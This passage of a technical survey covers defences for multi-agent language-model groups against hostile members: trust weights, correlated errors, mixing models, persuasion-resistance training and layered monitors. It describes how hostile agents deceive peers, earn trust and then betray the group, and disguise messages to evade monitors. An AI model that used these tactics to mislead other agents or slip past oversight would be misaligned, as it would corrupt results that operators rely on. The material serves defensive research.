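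Suppose a hostile agent falsely reports that about 90% of an honest peer's messages were bad. If the agent receiving the report has never dealt with that peer, the report differs from its own estimate by only 1.3 times the uncertainty, and the lie may well pass. After the agent has seen 20 good messages from the peer, the difference is about 8.5 times the uncertainty, and the same lie clearly fails. The protection is therefore weakest at the start, when agents most need others' opinions.

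With three hostile agents out of five, RAPS answered 83.0% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33.3% when Li and colleagues switched off the reputation system. With no hostile agents, it scored 88.2%. The hostile agents were told to give misleading reasoning, and the honest agents ran on a capable commercial model that could often recognise it as misleading. But an honest agent that finds a misleading argument convincing would rate the agent that made it as reliable.

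### Lasting identities and a representative past

All these systems need to recognise an agent from one question to the next. An agent that can return under a new name can lose its old record. Under the credibility scheme, an agent whose score had fallen to 0.2 would gain by rejoining at 0.5. Starting newcomers near zero removes that incentive, but then honest newcomers have almost no influence until they have proved themselves. MiniRep's cap also depends on knowing which model each agent runs on. A registry could record this, but an attacker who can register copies of one model as different models avoids the cap.

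Trust weights work best when a group handles many similar questions and learns some of the correct answers. A group that meets only once has no track record to base the weights on. If nobody can check the answers, the group can base the weights only on the agents' opinions of one another, or on a judge that may share their mistakes.

An agent's record must also predict how reliable it will be on the next question. Zhang and colleagues stress that reliability depends heavily on the task, so a good record in algebra may mean little in law. Separate weights for each subject would help, but each would then rest on fewer results. An attacker can also earn trust by telling the truth on other topics and lie only on the one it cares about. Abedini and colleagues note that this would be harder for their scheme to handle, because the warm-up questions might not cover that topic.

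### Too much influence in one place

Trust weights can make a group less accurate even if every agent is honest. In the earlier example of seven agents that are each right 80% of the time, an equal vote is right 96.7% of the time. If one agent has more weight than the other six together, that agent decides every vote, and the group's accuracy falls to 80%. If that agent turns hostile, it can make the group wrong on any vote.

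Weights can easily become this unequal. In MiniRep's formula for the past record, an agent with long-term scores of 0.8 for both correctness and quality counts about 12 times as much as an agent with 0.6 for both, other things being equal. Three agents with the better record would outweigh seven with the weaker one by about five to one if each ran on a different model. If those three then betrayed the group, only the check on the current answer could prevent a wrong result.

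Capping individual weights would limit the damage. If no agent could count for more than twice as much as any other, the most trusted of seven agents would hold at most a quarter of the total weight. But the group would make less use of its best members, and a known bad agent would keep at least half the weight of a good one unless the operator removed it.

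## Mixing different models in the group

Voting rules, filters and trust weights work best when honest agents make different mistakes, because a mistaken agent then usually has peers who can outvote or correct it. But in many groups, every agent runs on the same model. MiniRep's cap on agents that share a model reduces their weight but doesn't make their answers more varied. Replacing some of these agents with ones that run on other models might add variety. However, different models also make many of the same mistakes, and much of the measured benefit seems to come from adding a stronger model rather than just a different one.

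### Why copies give weak protection

Copies of one model have the same training, so a question that misleads one copy tends to mislead the rest. They also tend to accept the same arguments, so an attacker that can persuade one copy may be able to persuade the others with the same argument.

Models differ in how easily they change their minds. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), persuasion tactics made lasting changes of opinion more common in agents running on GPT and Mistral models, while agents running on Llama often changed their opinions even without them. An attacker may also find it easier to persuade models from its own family. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that Claude Opus changed the verdicts of its own model family more often than those of others, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions, though this wasn't true of every model.

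Discussion can make copies even more alike. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 copies of a small model different roles and opening opinions, and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents spent ten rounds rewriting their own opinions alone. The opinions lost 44% of their variance on average when the agents worked alone, but they lost more in discussion in 98 of 108 comparisons. This suggests that giving copies different roles won't keep them independent for long, though the experiment didn't measure errors, because the topics have no right answer.

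### The effective number of voters

A formula from survey statistics converts a group with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between two agents' errors. r is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all agents fail on exactly the same questions.

The effective number in the formula is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much by chance as the average of the correlated votes. If n votes are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one vote divided by n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each vote also varies together with the n − 1 others.

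Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 voters. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 would raise the effective number for the nine agents to 3. The earlier majority-vote calculation, in which seven agents did much better than one, assumed a correlation of zero.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about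 94% in a simulation where their errors were independent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on competition mathematics. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. On such questions, neither voting rules nor trust weights can select the right answer, because no agent has given it.

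### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest comparison of models' errors. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. Choosing the best model from each developer may therefore produce a less varied group than it seems.

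Agreement can be even higher in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, those three models count as about 1.2 independent voters.

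Mixing model families lowers the correlation only a little. On a broad set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same supplier and 0.46 between models from different suppliers. For nine agents, this difference raises the number of effective voters from 1.7 to 1.9. The gain over identical copies is probably larger, because the same-supplier pairs in this comparison were different models, such as Claude Opus and Claude Haiku.

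Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a clear fall in correlation may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is:

```
shared error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))
```

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% of false claims reduces it more, to 6.8%.

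Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they read the judgements of 15 open models from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the judgements another way, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

On a set of formal logic questions, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a mixed group of eight agents beat the best single-model group by 14 percentage points. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), however, found that mixed groups only occasionally beat the best single-model group. The quality of the members may partly explain the difference, since a weaker member adds more mistakes as well as different ones. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when its members were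 about equally good.

### Replacing one agent out of three

The idea of pairing sound models with compromised ones dates from at least January 2024, when *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) tested it on requests for offensive or dangerous content. In one test, a Llama-2 model that had lost its safety training and was instructed to be harmful held discussions with the ordinary safe version. Over two rounds, the harmful model's toxicity score fell from 0.62 to 0.43, whereas it fell only to 0.53 when the model reviewed its own answers alone. But when a neutral copy of an older GPT model talked to a harmful copy, the neutral copy's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67.

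In June 2026, Nilayam and colleagues measured both directions of influence by changing one agent in a group of three. The agents answered a question and then revised their answers, for five rounds in all. Two agents were always copies of the same model. The third was another copy, an honest agent running a different model, or a hostile agent running that different model with instructions to defend a plausible wrong answer. In the main test, the copies ran on Llama-3.1-70B, and the different model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each group answered 262 hard mathematics problems three times.

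The main measure was the share of revisions that were harmful. A revision was an answer that an honest Llama agent changed after the first exchange, and it counted as harmful if it ended up wrong, even if the original answer was also wrong. The share was 89% among copies, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the hostile one.

Harmful revisions rose from 11% of all answers among copies to 40% with the hostile newcomer, mainly because the agents changed their answers more often. Copies revised 12% of their answers after the first exchange, while agents facing the hostile newcomer revised 44%. The share of revisions that were harmful barely changed, from 89% to 90%. With the honest newcomer, 15% of all answers changed for the worse and 27% for the better.

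### The break-even probability

A developer who adds a model from outside may not know whether it is honest. Nilayam and colleagues call the improvement from an honest newcomer the honest bonus and the deterioration from a hostile one the adversarial penalty. If the newcomer is hostile with probability q, the expected benefit is (1 − q) × bonus − q × penalty. This is zero when

```
q = bonus / (bonus + penalty)
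```

Below this break-even probability, adding the newcomer helps on average. For Llama-3.1-70B, the bonus was 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points and the penalty was 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points, so the break-even probability is 53.9 / 54.8, or 0.98. For GPT-4.1, the bonus was 14.8 points and the penalty was 2.1 points, which gives 0.88.

Taken literally, the first figure means that adding a newcomer would be worthwhile even if it were almost certainly hostile. The figure is so high because 89% of revisions among copies were already harmful, which left little room for a larger penalty. The table therefore also applies the formula to the last-round accuracy of the original model's agents.

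| Original model and questions | Measure | Copies only | Honest newcomer | Hostile newcomer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | Harmful share of revisions | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% | 0.98 |
| | Final accuracy | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | Harmful share of revisions | 73.6% | 58.8% | 75.7% | 0.88 |
| | Final accuracy | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 0.96 |
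| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school problems | Harmful share of revisions | 84.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% | 0.76 |
| | Final accuracy | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 0.34 |

If accuracy is the measure, the break-even probability falls to 0.59 for Llama-3.1-70B and to 0.34 for the very small Llama model. It rises for GPT-4.1, because the hostile newcomer hardly lowered that model's accuracy.

These figures treat a new error as no worse than a missed correction. If a new error is twice as bad, the figure for Llama-3.1-70B drops from 0.59 to 0.42. The figures also depend on the attacker, which was only instructed to defend a wrong answer. A more persuasive attacker would raise the penalty and lower the break-even probability further.

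### When a hostile agent is already present

Nilayam and colleagues also asked whether a different honest model can protect a group that already contains an attacker. They measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the honest agents all start right but don't all stay right. For Llama-3.1-70B on hard mathematics, one hostile copy raised the flip rate from 13.6% to 30.8%. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest copies in the attacked group, the rate fell to 6.1%, less than half the rate with no attacker.

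The same replacement lowered GPT-4.1's flip rate from 9.1% to 5.4% on hard mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% on university-level science problems. A clean group of copies had a flip rate of only 0.4% on the science problems, so the replacement removed much of the increase there but not all of it.

Part of this improvement comes from a change in which agents count as honest. The attacked group of copies had two honest Llama agents that could flip. In the mixed group, the honest agents were one Llama agent and the newcomer, which is much better at mathematics. If the two Llama agents flipped independently and equally often, a combined rate of 30.8% would mean 16.8% for each, since 1 − 0.832² = 0.308. Replacing one of them with a newcomer that never flipped would then lower the group's flip rate to 16.8%, even if the newcomer didn't help the remaining Llama agent.

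Copies tend to flip together, so the effect of this change is probably smaller. The mixed group's flip rate is also well below 16.8%, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b did help its neighbour. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions that two Llama agents get right at first differ slightly from those that one Llama agent and gpt-oss-120b get right.

### Diversity or strength

The newcomer's strength also matters for the first result. When each model worked with copies of itself, gpt-oss-120b initially solved 80% of the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 76% and Llama-3.1-70B 44%. The honest bonus was largest where the newcomer had the largest advantage.

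A follow-up, *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, November 2026), tested this directly by comparing nine pairings of an original model and a newcomer on mathematics. In the six pairings where the newcomer was stronger, it raised the original agents' accuracy by an average of 9.6 points more than another copy of the original model did. In the three where it was weaker, the average gain was 0.5 points. If different ways of thinking were the main benefit, weaker newcomers should have helped more.

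The gains closely followed a simple formula:

```
gain ≈ 1.09 × newcomer's advantage in accuracy × reception
```

Reception is the share of cases in which an agent that began wrong becomes right after an exchange with a newcomer that began right. For Llama-3.1-70B, the advantage was 36.0 points and reception was 71%, which gives a gain of about 28 points and matches the observed gain. The fit is close partly because the gain and reception both depend on the same corrected answers. But the formula also gave reasonable predictions for two new pairings with Qwen-7B. A newcomer with an advantage of 9 points raised Qwen-7B's accuracy by 8 points, and one with an advantage of 22 points raised it by 17.

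A larger model from the same family can also help. Qwen-72B, which had a 7-point advantage, raised the accuracy of Qwen-7B agents by 3.4 points. Their reception was somewhat lower than with a model from another family, but the difference was within the margin of error. Giving copies of the same model different instructions worked less well. Three copies of Gemma-3-12B were told to be careful, critical or concise, and were given different amounts of randomness. At least one was initially right slightly more often than with ordinary copies, but the majority was right at most 63.7% of the time, compared with 67.9%.

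If the benefit comes mainly from one strong model, a developer could ask that model alone. In the nine cases examined where the newcomer was stronger, discussion used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to the newcomer, and the group's best round beat the newcomer's first answer in only three of them. But if a developer relied on one model and that model were compromised, nothing would limit the damage.

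The clearest test of whether adding a different model helps even when it isn't stronger used questions that require several facts. The added model, Qwen-7B, was 11 points less accurate than the Gemma-3-12B agents. In a group made up only of Gemma copies, one of them hostile, the honest copies ended 9.5 points below a Gemma group with no hostile agent. When Qwen-7B replaced one honest copy, the remaining honest copy was 5 points above the group with no hostile agent after the first exchange and 3 points below it at the end. Adding a weaker model may therefore have reduced the damage, but this was a single run of 300 questions, and the final result could be anywhere from 8 points below that group to 2 points above it.

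Mixing models doesn't stop persuasion. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four agents assessed job applicants over five rounds, and one of them had biased instructions for two consecutive rounds. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers removed the instructions, even when each agent ran on a different model.

### Each supplier is another possible attacker

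A stronger newcomer is also more dangerous if it turns hostile. In the follow-up by Nilayam and colleagues, after one exchange, stronger hostile newcomers made agents abandon right answers 10.2 points more often than copies did, while weaker ones did so only 0.4 points more often. Weaker attackers still did harm over time. By the last round, a hostile Qwen-7B had lowered the Gemma agents' accuracy by 4.5 points.

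In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied groups that combine models from different parties. They simulated this with five separately trained versions of one small model, and added a sixth they had made malicious. In discussions, the average score across ten datasets fell by up to 4.8%. In systems that send each question to only one model, it fell by up to 35%, because no other model could outvote a malicious one. When an outside model scored the first answers and excluded the worst agents, the systems recovered about 95–97% of their original performance on average, but the operator also has to trust that outside model.

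Adding suppliers makes it more likely that at least one is compromised, but less likely that all the agents are. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and that a compromised supplier turns all its agents hostile. If five agents come from one supplier, there is a 2% chance that all of them are hostile. If they come from five different suppliers, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is hostile, but only about a 0.008% chance that three or more are.

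Which group is safer depends on how much damage a hostile minority can do. The mixed group does better if the hostile agents spoil fewer than about 21% (2 / 9.6) of the answers it would otherwise get right. Liu and colleagues found that one hostile agent among five spoiled 8–15% of such answers with GPT-4o, which favours five suppliers. In Ju and colleagues' study, the honest majority lost about 63% of its accuracy to a trained attacker, which favours one supplier, although those agents ran on a small, easily persuaded model.

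An operator can reduce the added risk by running open models on its own computers, so that a supplier can't change them or read the discussion. This doesn't help if the model was already malicious when the operator downloaded it.

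## Training agents to resist persuasion

A defender can also make the honest agents less likely to be swayed by misleading arguments that reach them. In the opinion model, this lowers their susceptibility. The easiest method is to instruct the agents to hold to their own judgement, which works for some models and hardly at all for others. Training the underlying model has given much stronger results, but it could also teach agents to ignore good corrections.

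### Instructions to hold firm

Abedini and colleagues varied how agreeable and how persuasive the honest agents were instructed to be. Highly agreeable agents had to move most of the way towards the position of any peer that gave a reason. Moderately agreeable agents had to move only if a peer pointed out something they had missed, a contradiction with the question or a serious flaw in their logic. Persuasiveness was how firmly an agent argued for its own answer.

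The table shows the attack success rate with one attacker among six agents, averaged over the three attacker positions and both sets of questions.

| Model | Highly agreeable, unpersuasive | Moderately agreeable, unpersuasive | Moderately agreeable, moderately persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 32% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 17% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32% | 17% | 12% |
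| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 28% | 19% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 69% | 67% |

Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, gained very little. Abedini and colleagues suggest that it has trouble maintaining its assigned behaviour. They did not test this directly, but the model was also unsteady with no attacker present, when the corresponding rate was 12–14%, compared with at most 6% for the other models.

The small change for GPT-5 mini in the second column combines two large changes in opposite directions. Among unpersuasive agents, lower agreeableness cut the rate from 83% to 55% when the attacker was the hub of a star, but raised it from about 3% to 19% in fully connected groups. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal in the earlier example.

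These figures probably overstate what a developer would gain, because the comparison starts with agents told to be gullible, an instruction ordinary agents don't have. The published rates also don't include honest agents with the most stubborn setting, which lets an agent change its answer only when a peer proves that answer impossible.

### Why stubborn groups agree less often

The opinion model shows what firmness costs. Two outer agents in a star hear the same hub, so only their first beliefs can keep them apart. With susceptibility ψ, the gap that remains between them is:

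```
final gap = (1 − ψ) × first gap
```

Suppose one agent initially assigns an answer a probability of 90%, the other assigns it 30%, and the hub settles at 60%. With a susceptibility of 0.8, the agents end at 66% and 54%, so both favour the answer. With a susceptibility of 0.25, they end at 82.5% and 37.5% and still disagree.

Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn groups may agree less often, but they base this on the model and on other studies, and did not measure how often their own stubborn groups agreed. The closest measurement comes from the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, in which merely warning agents about hostile members made them agree less often. This matters less when a group settles its differences by voting, but the discussion beforehand can then do less to improve the vote.

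### Training on moments of pressure

Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents' model on examples of its own behaviour under attack. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Collect.** Run discussions with a hostile agent and save everything each honest agent had read before it replied.
2. **Find the reference answer.** Look up what the same agent answered in the same round of a discussion of the same question without an attacker.
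3. **Sample.** Have the model write four new replies to the saved messages, and eight more if none of the four gives the reference answer.
4. **Label.** Call a reply consistent if it gives the reference answer and swayed if it gives any other.
5. **Train.** Pair a consistent reply with a swayed one from the same moment, and train the model to prefer the consistent one.

This produced 6,296 pairs, of which 5,652 went into training and the rest served as a check. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model so that preferred replies become more likely relative to rejected ones. For each pair, it minimises this quantity:

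```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p⁺ / p₀⁺) − log(p⁻ / p₀⁻) ] )
```

Here p⁺ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the consistent reply, and p₀⁺ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The symbols p⁻ and p₀⁻ are the corresponding probabilities for the swayed reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the consistent reply and halves that of the swayed one, the loss falls to 0.626.

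The method needs no answer key, so a developer can use questions whose answers nobody has checked. But it only produces training data from moments when some of the agent's replies are swayed and others are not. If all twelve replies are swayed, there is no consistent reply to prefer, so the moment is left out. The data may therefore under-represent the most effective hostile messages.

### How well it worked

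The table gives the average accuracy over three runs of three honest agents on 400 test questions not used in training. The second attacker came from another group's earlier work, and the honest agents had not trained against it.

| Honest agents | No attack | Ju and colleagues' attacker | Attacker from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| Trained | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

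Training cut the accuracy lost to the stronger attack from 43.5 points to 2.5, whereas the best message filter in the same experiment recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The result for the second attacker is perhaps more encouraging, because it suggests that the agents didn't just learn to recognise one opponent's style. After training, the defence adds no model calls to a discussion.

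The test conditions still favoured the trained agents. Ju and colleagues did not retrain their attacker against these agents, and an attacker that could practise on them might find arguments that still work. Each group contained only one hostile agent, so the test doesn't show how the trained agents would cope with several attackers working together. All the honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, and the training and test questions came from the same collection. Ju and colleagues also did not try the trained agents in their number game, where agents have to change their positions to agree.

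A defender must also be able to train the model. That rules out agents run by another company, and many commercial models unless the supplier offers a suitable training service.

### Consistent replies and correct ones

The training rewards the answer an agent would have given without the attacker, whether or not that answer is right. This is less crude than rewarding the agent's first answer, because if an honest peer corrected the agent in the second round of the discussion without the attacker, the training rewards the corrected answer for that round.

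But if the undisturbed answer was wrong, the training rewards the mistake. A reply that gives the right answer counts as swayed, and the model learns to avoid it. This may not be rare, since about 31% of the untrained agents' final answers on the test questions were wrong even without an attack.

Some replies also count as swayed by chance. When Ju and colleagues had untrained agents answer the same messages twice, the two answers matched only 84.7% of the time from the second round on. The training may therefore partly teach the model to give its usual answer more reliably, which could explain why accuracy rose slightly without an attack.

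That rise doesn't show that the agents still accept good corrections. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that corrections and new errors can offset each other in a group's overall result. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right at first. Untrained agents who spoil 10 of those and correct 19 others finish with 69 right. Trained agents who spoil only 2 and correct 13 finish with 71, despite accepting almost a third fewer corrections. Ju and colleagues don't report the number of corrections separately.

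Even before they are trained to resist persuasion, agents may correct themselves too little. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that, on logic problems, agents in a minority kept a right answer more readily than they gave up a wrong one. A discussion's success depended largely on whether agents could overturn a wrong consensus. Training that makes every answer harder to change would make agents correct themselves even less.

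### Training in both directions

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of the danger. It compares training a model only to resist persuasion with training it both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones.

To make the training data, two small models discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the speaker wrote several alternative replies, some under instructions to be receptive and some under instructions to resist, and each reply began its own branch of the conversation. A program then scored every reply:

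```
score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0
                 + the scores of all replies that directly follow it
```

A reply that objects to a wrong claim without giving an answer scores 0 for itself. If two right answers follow it and the branches end there, its total is 2. A reply that accepts the wrong claim and leads to no better answer scores 0. The researchers again used DPO, training the model to prefer the higher-scoring reply. Examples of resistance were more common than examples of acceptance, so they removed some to balance the two. Unlike Ju and colleagues' method, this one needs the right answers.

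They then tested the models on new conversations. In half of them, the model held the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, these positions were reversed.

| Model | Training | Kept the right answer | Accepted the right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
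| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training agents only to resist persuasion cut their acceptance of good corrections by two thirds or more. It didn't improve the largest model's resistance on average, and in some runs that model learned to refuse to answer questions. Balanced training, which teaches agents both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good corrections, improved both abilities in the two Llama models. It made Mistral-7B much harder to mislead but slightly harder to correct.

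Which kind of training is worthwhile depends on what share of challenges are misleading. Resist-only training improved Llama-3.1-8B by 27.6 points on misleading challenges but worsened it by 39.8 on good ones, so it helps only if more than about 59% of challenges are misleading. That share may well be lower in a group with one hostile member and several competent honest ones. For balanced training, the threshold is about 19% for Mistral-7B, and the Llama models have none.

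The loss also affects groups with no attacker. In the experiments with mixed models, the benefit of a stronger newcomer was roughly proportional to how often the original agents accepted its corrections, so an agent that accepts about a fifth as many corrections, like the resist-only Llama-3.1-70B, would gain about a fifth as much.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw a related effect when they paired the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the 8-billion one. When neither model was trained to handle persuasion, accuracy on trivia depended on which model spoke first, and was 8.7 points lower in the worse order. A larger model trained only to resist persuasion tended to derail the discussion by always disagreeing, which lowered its partner's accuracy. With balanced training, the larger model usually raised the smaller one's accuracy in either order, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to about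 74%.

### Accepting everything is not openness

An agent can also score well on accepting corrections by agreeing with everyone. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues tested nine models on knowledge and safety questions. If a model first answered correctly, it received three messages arguing for a plausible wrong option. If it first answered incorrectly, it received three arguing for the right one. The messages used the same styles of argument in both cases, so their tone gave little clue to which side was right.

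On knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.7% of good corrections but also abandoned 96.7% of its right answers. GPT-4o was more selective, accepting 85.3% of corrections and abandoning 51.1% of its right answers, but misleading persuasion still lowered its accuracy from 56% to 27%.

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with Holistic DPO, which rewards the model for refuting misleading messages, accepting good ones, and answering correctly before anyone has tried to persuade it. On safety questions, accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. They report that this training improved both resistance and openness to correction. Neither instructing the model to be cautious nor training it only to resist achieved both.

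These conversations involved one persuader at a time. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) found the same two weaknesses when models interacted with several peers. The models struggled to resist misinformation and to use their peers' input to correct their own errors.

A developer could also leave the agents as they are and train a separate system to manage the discussion. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) does this with two controllers, one that selects which peers an agent hears from and one that adjusts how the agent behaves. It reports better results with fewer tokens, but it targets blind conformity in general, which is an easier problem than a hostile member.

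### How a trained agent decides

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what makes an agent with balanced training change its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they could correctly predict in 95.9% of cases whether it would switch, using only the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference.

This makes such an agent hard to persuade with bluster, but it can still be persuaded of wrong answers that its model already rates as plausible. Ju and colleagues' attacker argued for wrong options chosen at random, many of which the honest agents' model probably rated as unlikely. An attacker that always chose the most plausible wrong answer would be a harder test of their trained agents, even without any retraining.

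Neither Stengel-Eskin and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested balanced training against a hostile member trained to mislead a whole group. To fill this gap, researchers could put agents with each kind of training through the same discussions under attack, and count separately how many right answers they keep and how many wrong ones they correct.

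## Combining defences and testing the combination

Every defence described so far depends on some condition, and an attacker who breaks that condition can get past the defence. A developer who combines defences should therefore look for ones that depend on different conditions.

| Defence | What it depends on | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Hostile messages look different from honest ones | A hostile agent that writes like an honest one making a mistake |
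| Vote on final answers | Among honest agents, the right answer leads by more than the number of hostile votes | Persuasion before the vote, or a mistake that most honest agents share |
| Message filter | F is large enough, and agents judge replies soundly | More attackers than F, or a wrong reply that agents find convincing |
| Trust weights | Accurate feedback on past answers, and a past that resembles the current question | An agent that earns trust and then attacks |
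| Mixing models | Newcomers are honest and capable, and make different mistakes | A compromised supplier, or a mistake that the models share |
| Training against persuasion | Attacks resemble those in the training data | A new kind of argument |
| Check on the answer itself | A sound test, proof checker or source | A corrupted source, or a check that misses the error |

A persuasive argument for a wrong answer breaks several of these conditions at once. It can read like an honest mistake, so a monitor may miss it. Agents that find it convincing won't filter it out, and they will vote for the wrong answer. A vote on the answers from the Propose phase avoids this weakness, because no agent has read the attacker's argument yet. Running a program to see whether it works also avoids it.

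First answers can therefore be useful even if the group then discusses the question. The coordinating program could save them, compare them with the final vote, and alert a person whenever the discussion has reversed a clear majority. Some of these alerts would be for discussions that corrected a wrong majority.

### The arithmetic of layers

For a monitor followed by a second defence, the share of discussions that attackers spoil is:

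```
expected harm = attack rate × monitor's miss rate × success rate of the attacks it misses
```

Suppose 500 out of 10,000 discussions contain a hostile agent, and 60% of attacks succeed without a defence. The attackers then spoil 300 answers. Now suppose the developer adds a monitor that misses 10% of attacks, which lets 50 through, and trains the agents so that only 10% of attacks succeed. If the training works as well against those 50 attacks as against the rest, the attackers spoil 5 answers.

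That condition may not hold. Suppose 450 of the attacks are crude and 50 are subtle, and the monitor catches all the crude attacks but none of the subtle ones, while the trained agents resist exactly the same attacks. Each defence on its own still fails against 10% of attacks. But the 50 attacks that get past the monitor all succeed, so the attackers spoil 50 answers instead of 5. They would spoil the same number if the agents were trained and there were no monitor.

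Most real combinations probably lie between these extremes. The earlier formula for errors that two models share also applies to two defences. If each fails against 10% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail against 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of attacks. The attackers then spoil 18 or 19 answers, almost four times as many as they would if the failures were independent.

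*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) argues that layers favour the defender, because an attacker has to get through all of them. That advantage is smaller when two layers share a weakness, because an attacker who finds it can get through both with the same effort.

Multiplication can also overestimate the harm, because a monitor changes what attackers can write. In *Is Monitoring Enough?*, one attack lowered the groups' accuracy by 53 points without a monitor, and at least 91.6% of the messages in its disguised version got past the monitors. Multiplying would predict a loss of about 49 points, but the actual loss was at most 7.6, because the disguise made the messages less persuasive. A monitor can therefore prevent damage without raising an alarm, although the attack tailored to monitored discussions avoided much of the trade-off between disguise and persuasiveness.

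MiniRep is the clearest measured example so far of a layered defence. It combines trust weights with checks on the current answer and a cap on copies of one model. On mathematics, with seven strong agents and three weak ones, Zhang and colleagues found that it beat all seven alternatives in each of 28 attack conditions. In one condition, where the hostile agents gave different arguments for the same wrong conclusion, MiniRep scored 73% and the best alternative scored 55%. However, the study tested MiniRep only as a whole, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributed. It also leaves out discussion, the stage at which persuasion happens.

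### Where defences interfere

Mixing models can make a monitor less accurate. Suppose four honest copies of one model discuss a question with a hostile copy and an honest newcomer that runs on a different model. The honest copies have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.6 to the hostile copy. The newcomer has a different style and often disagrees, so its similarity to every other agent is 0.5. Under BlindGuard's formula, the average similarity to the group is 0.80 for an honest copy, 0.65 for the hostile copy and 0.58 for the newcomer. With a quota of one, the monitor would cut off the newcomer and leave the hostile copy connected.

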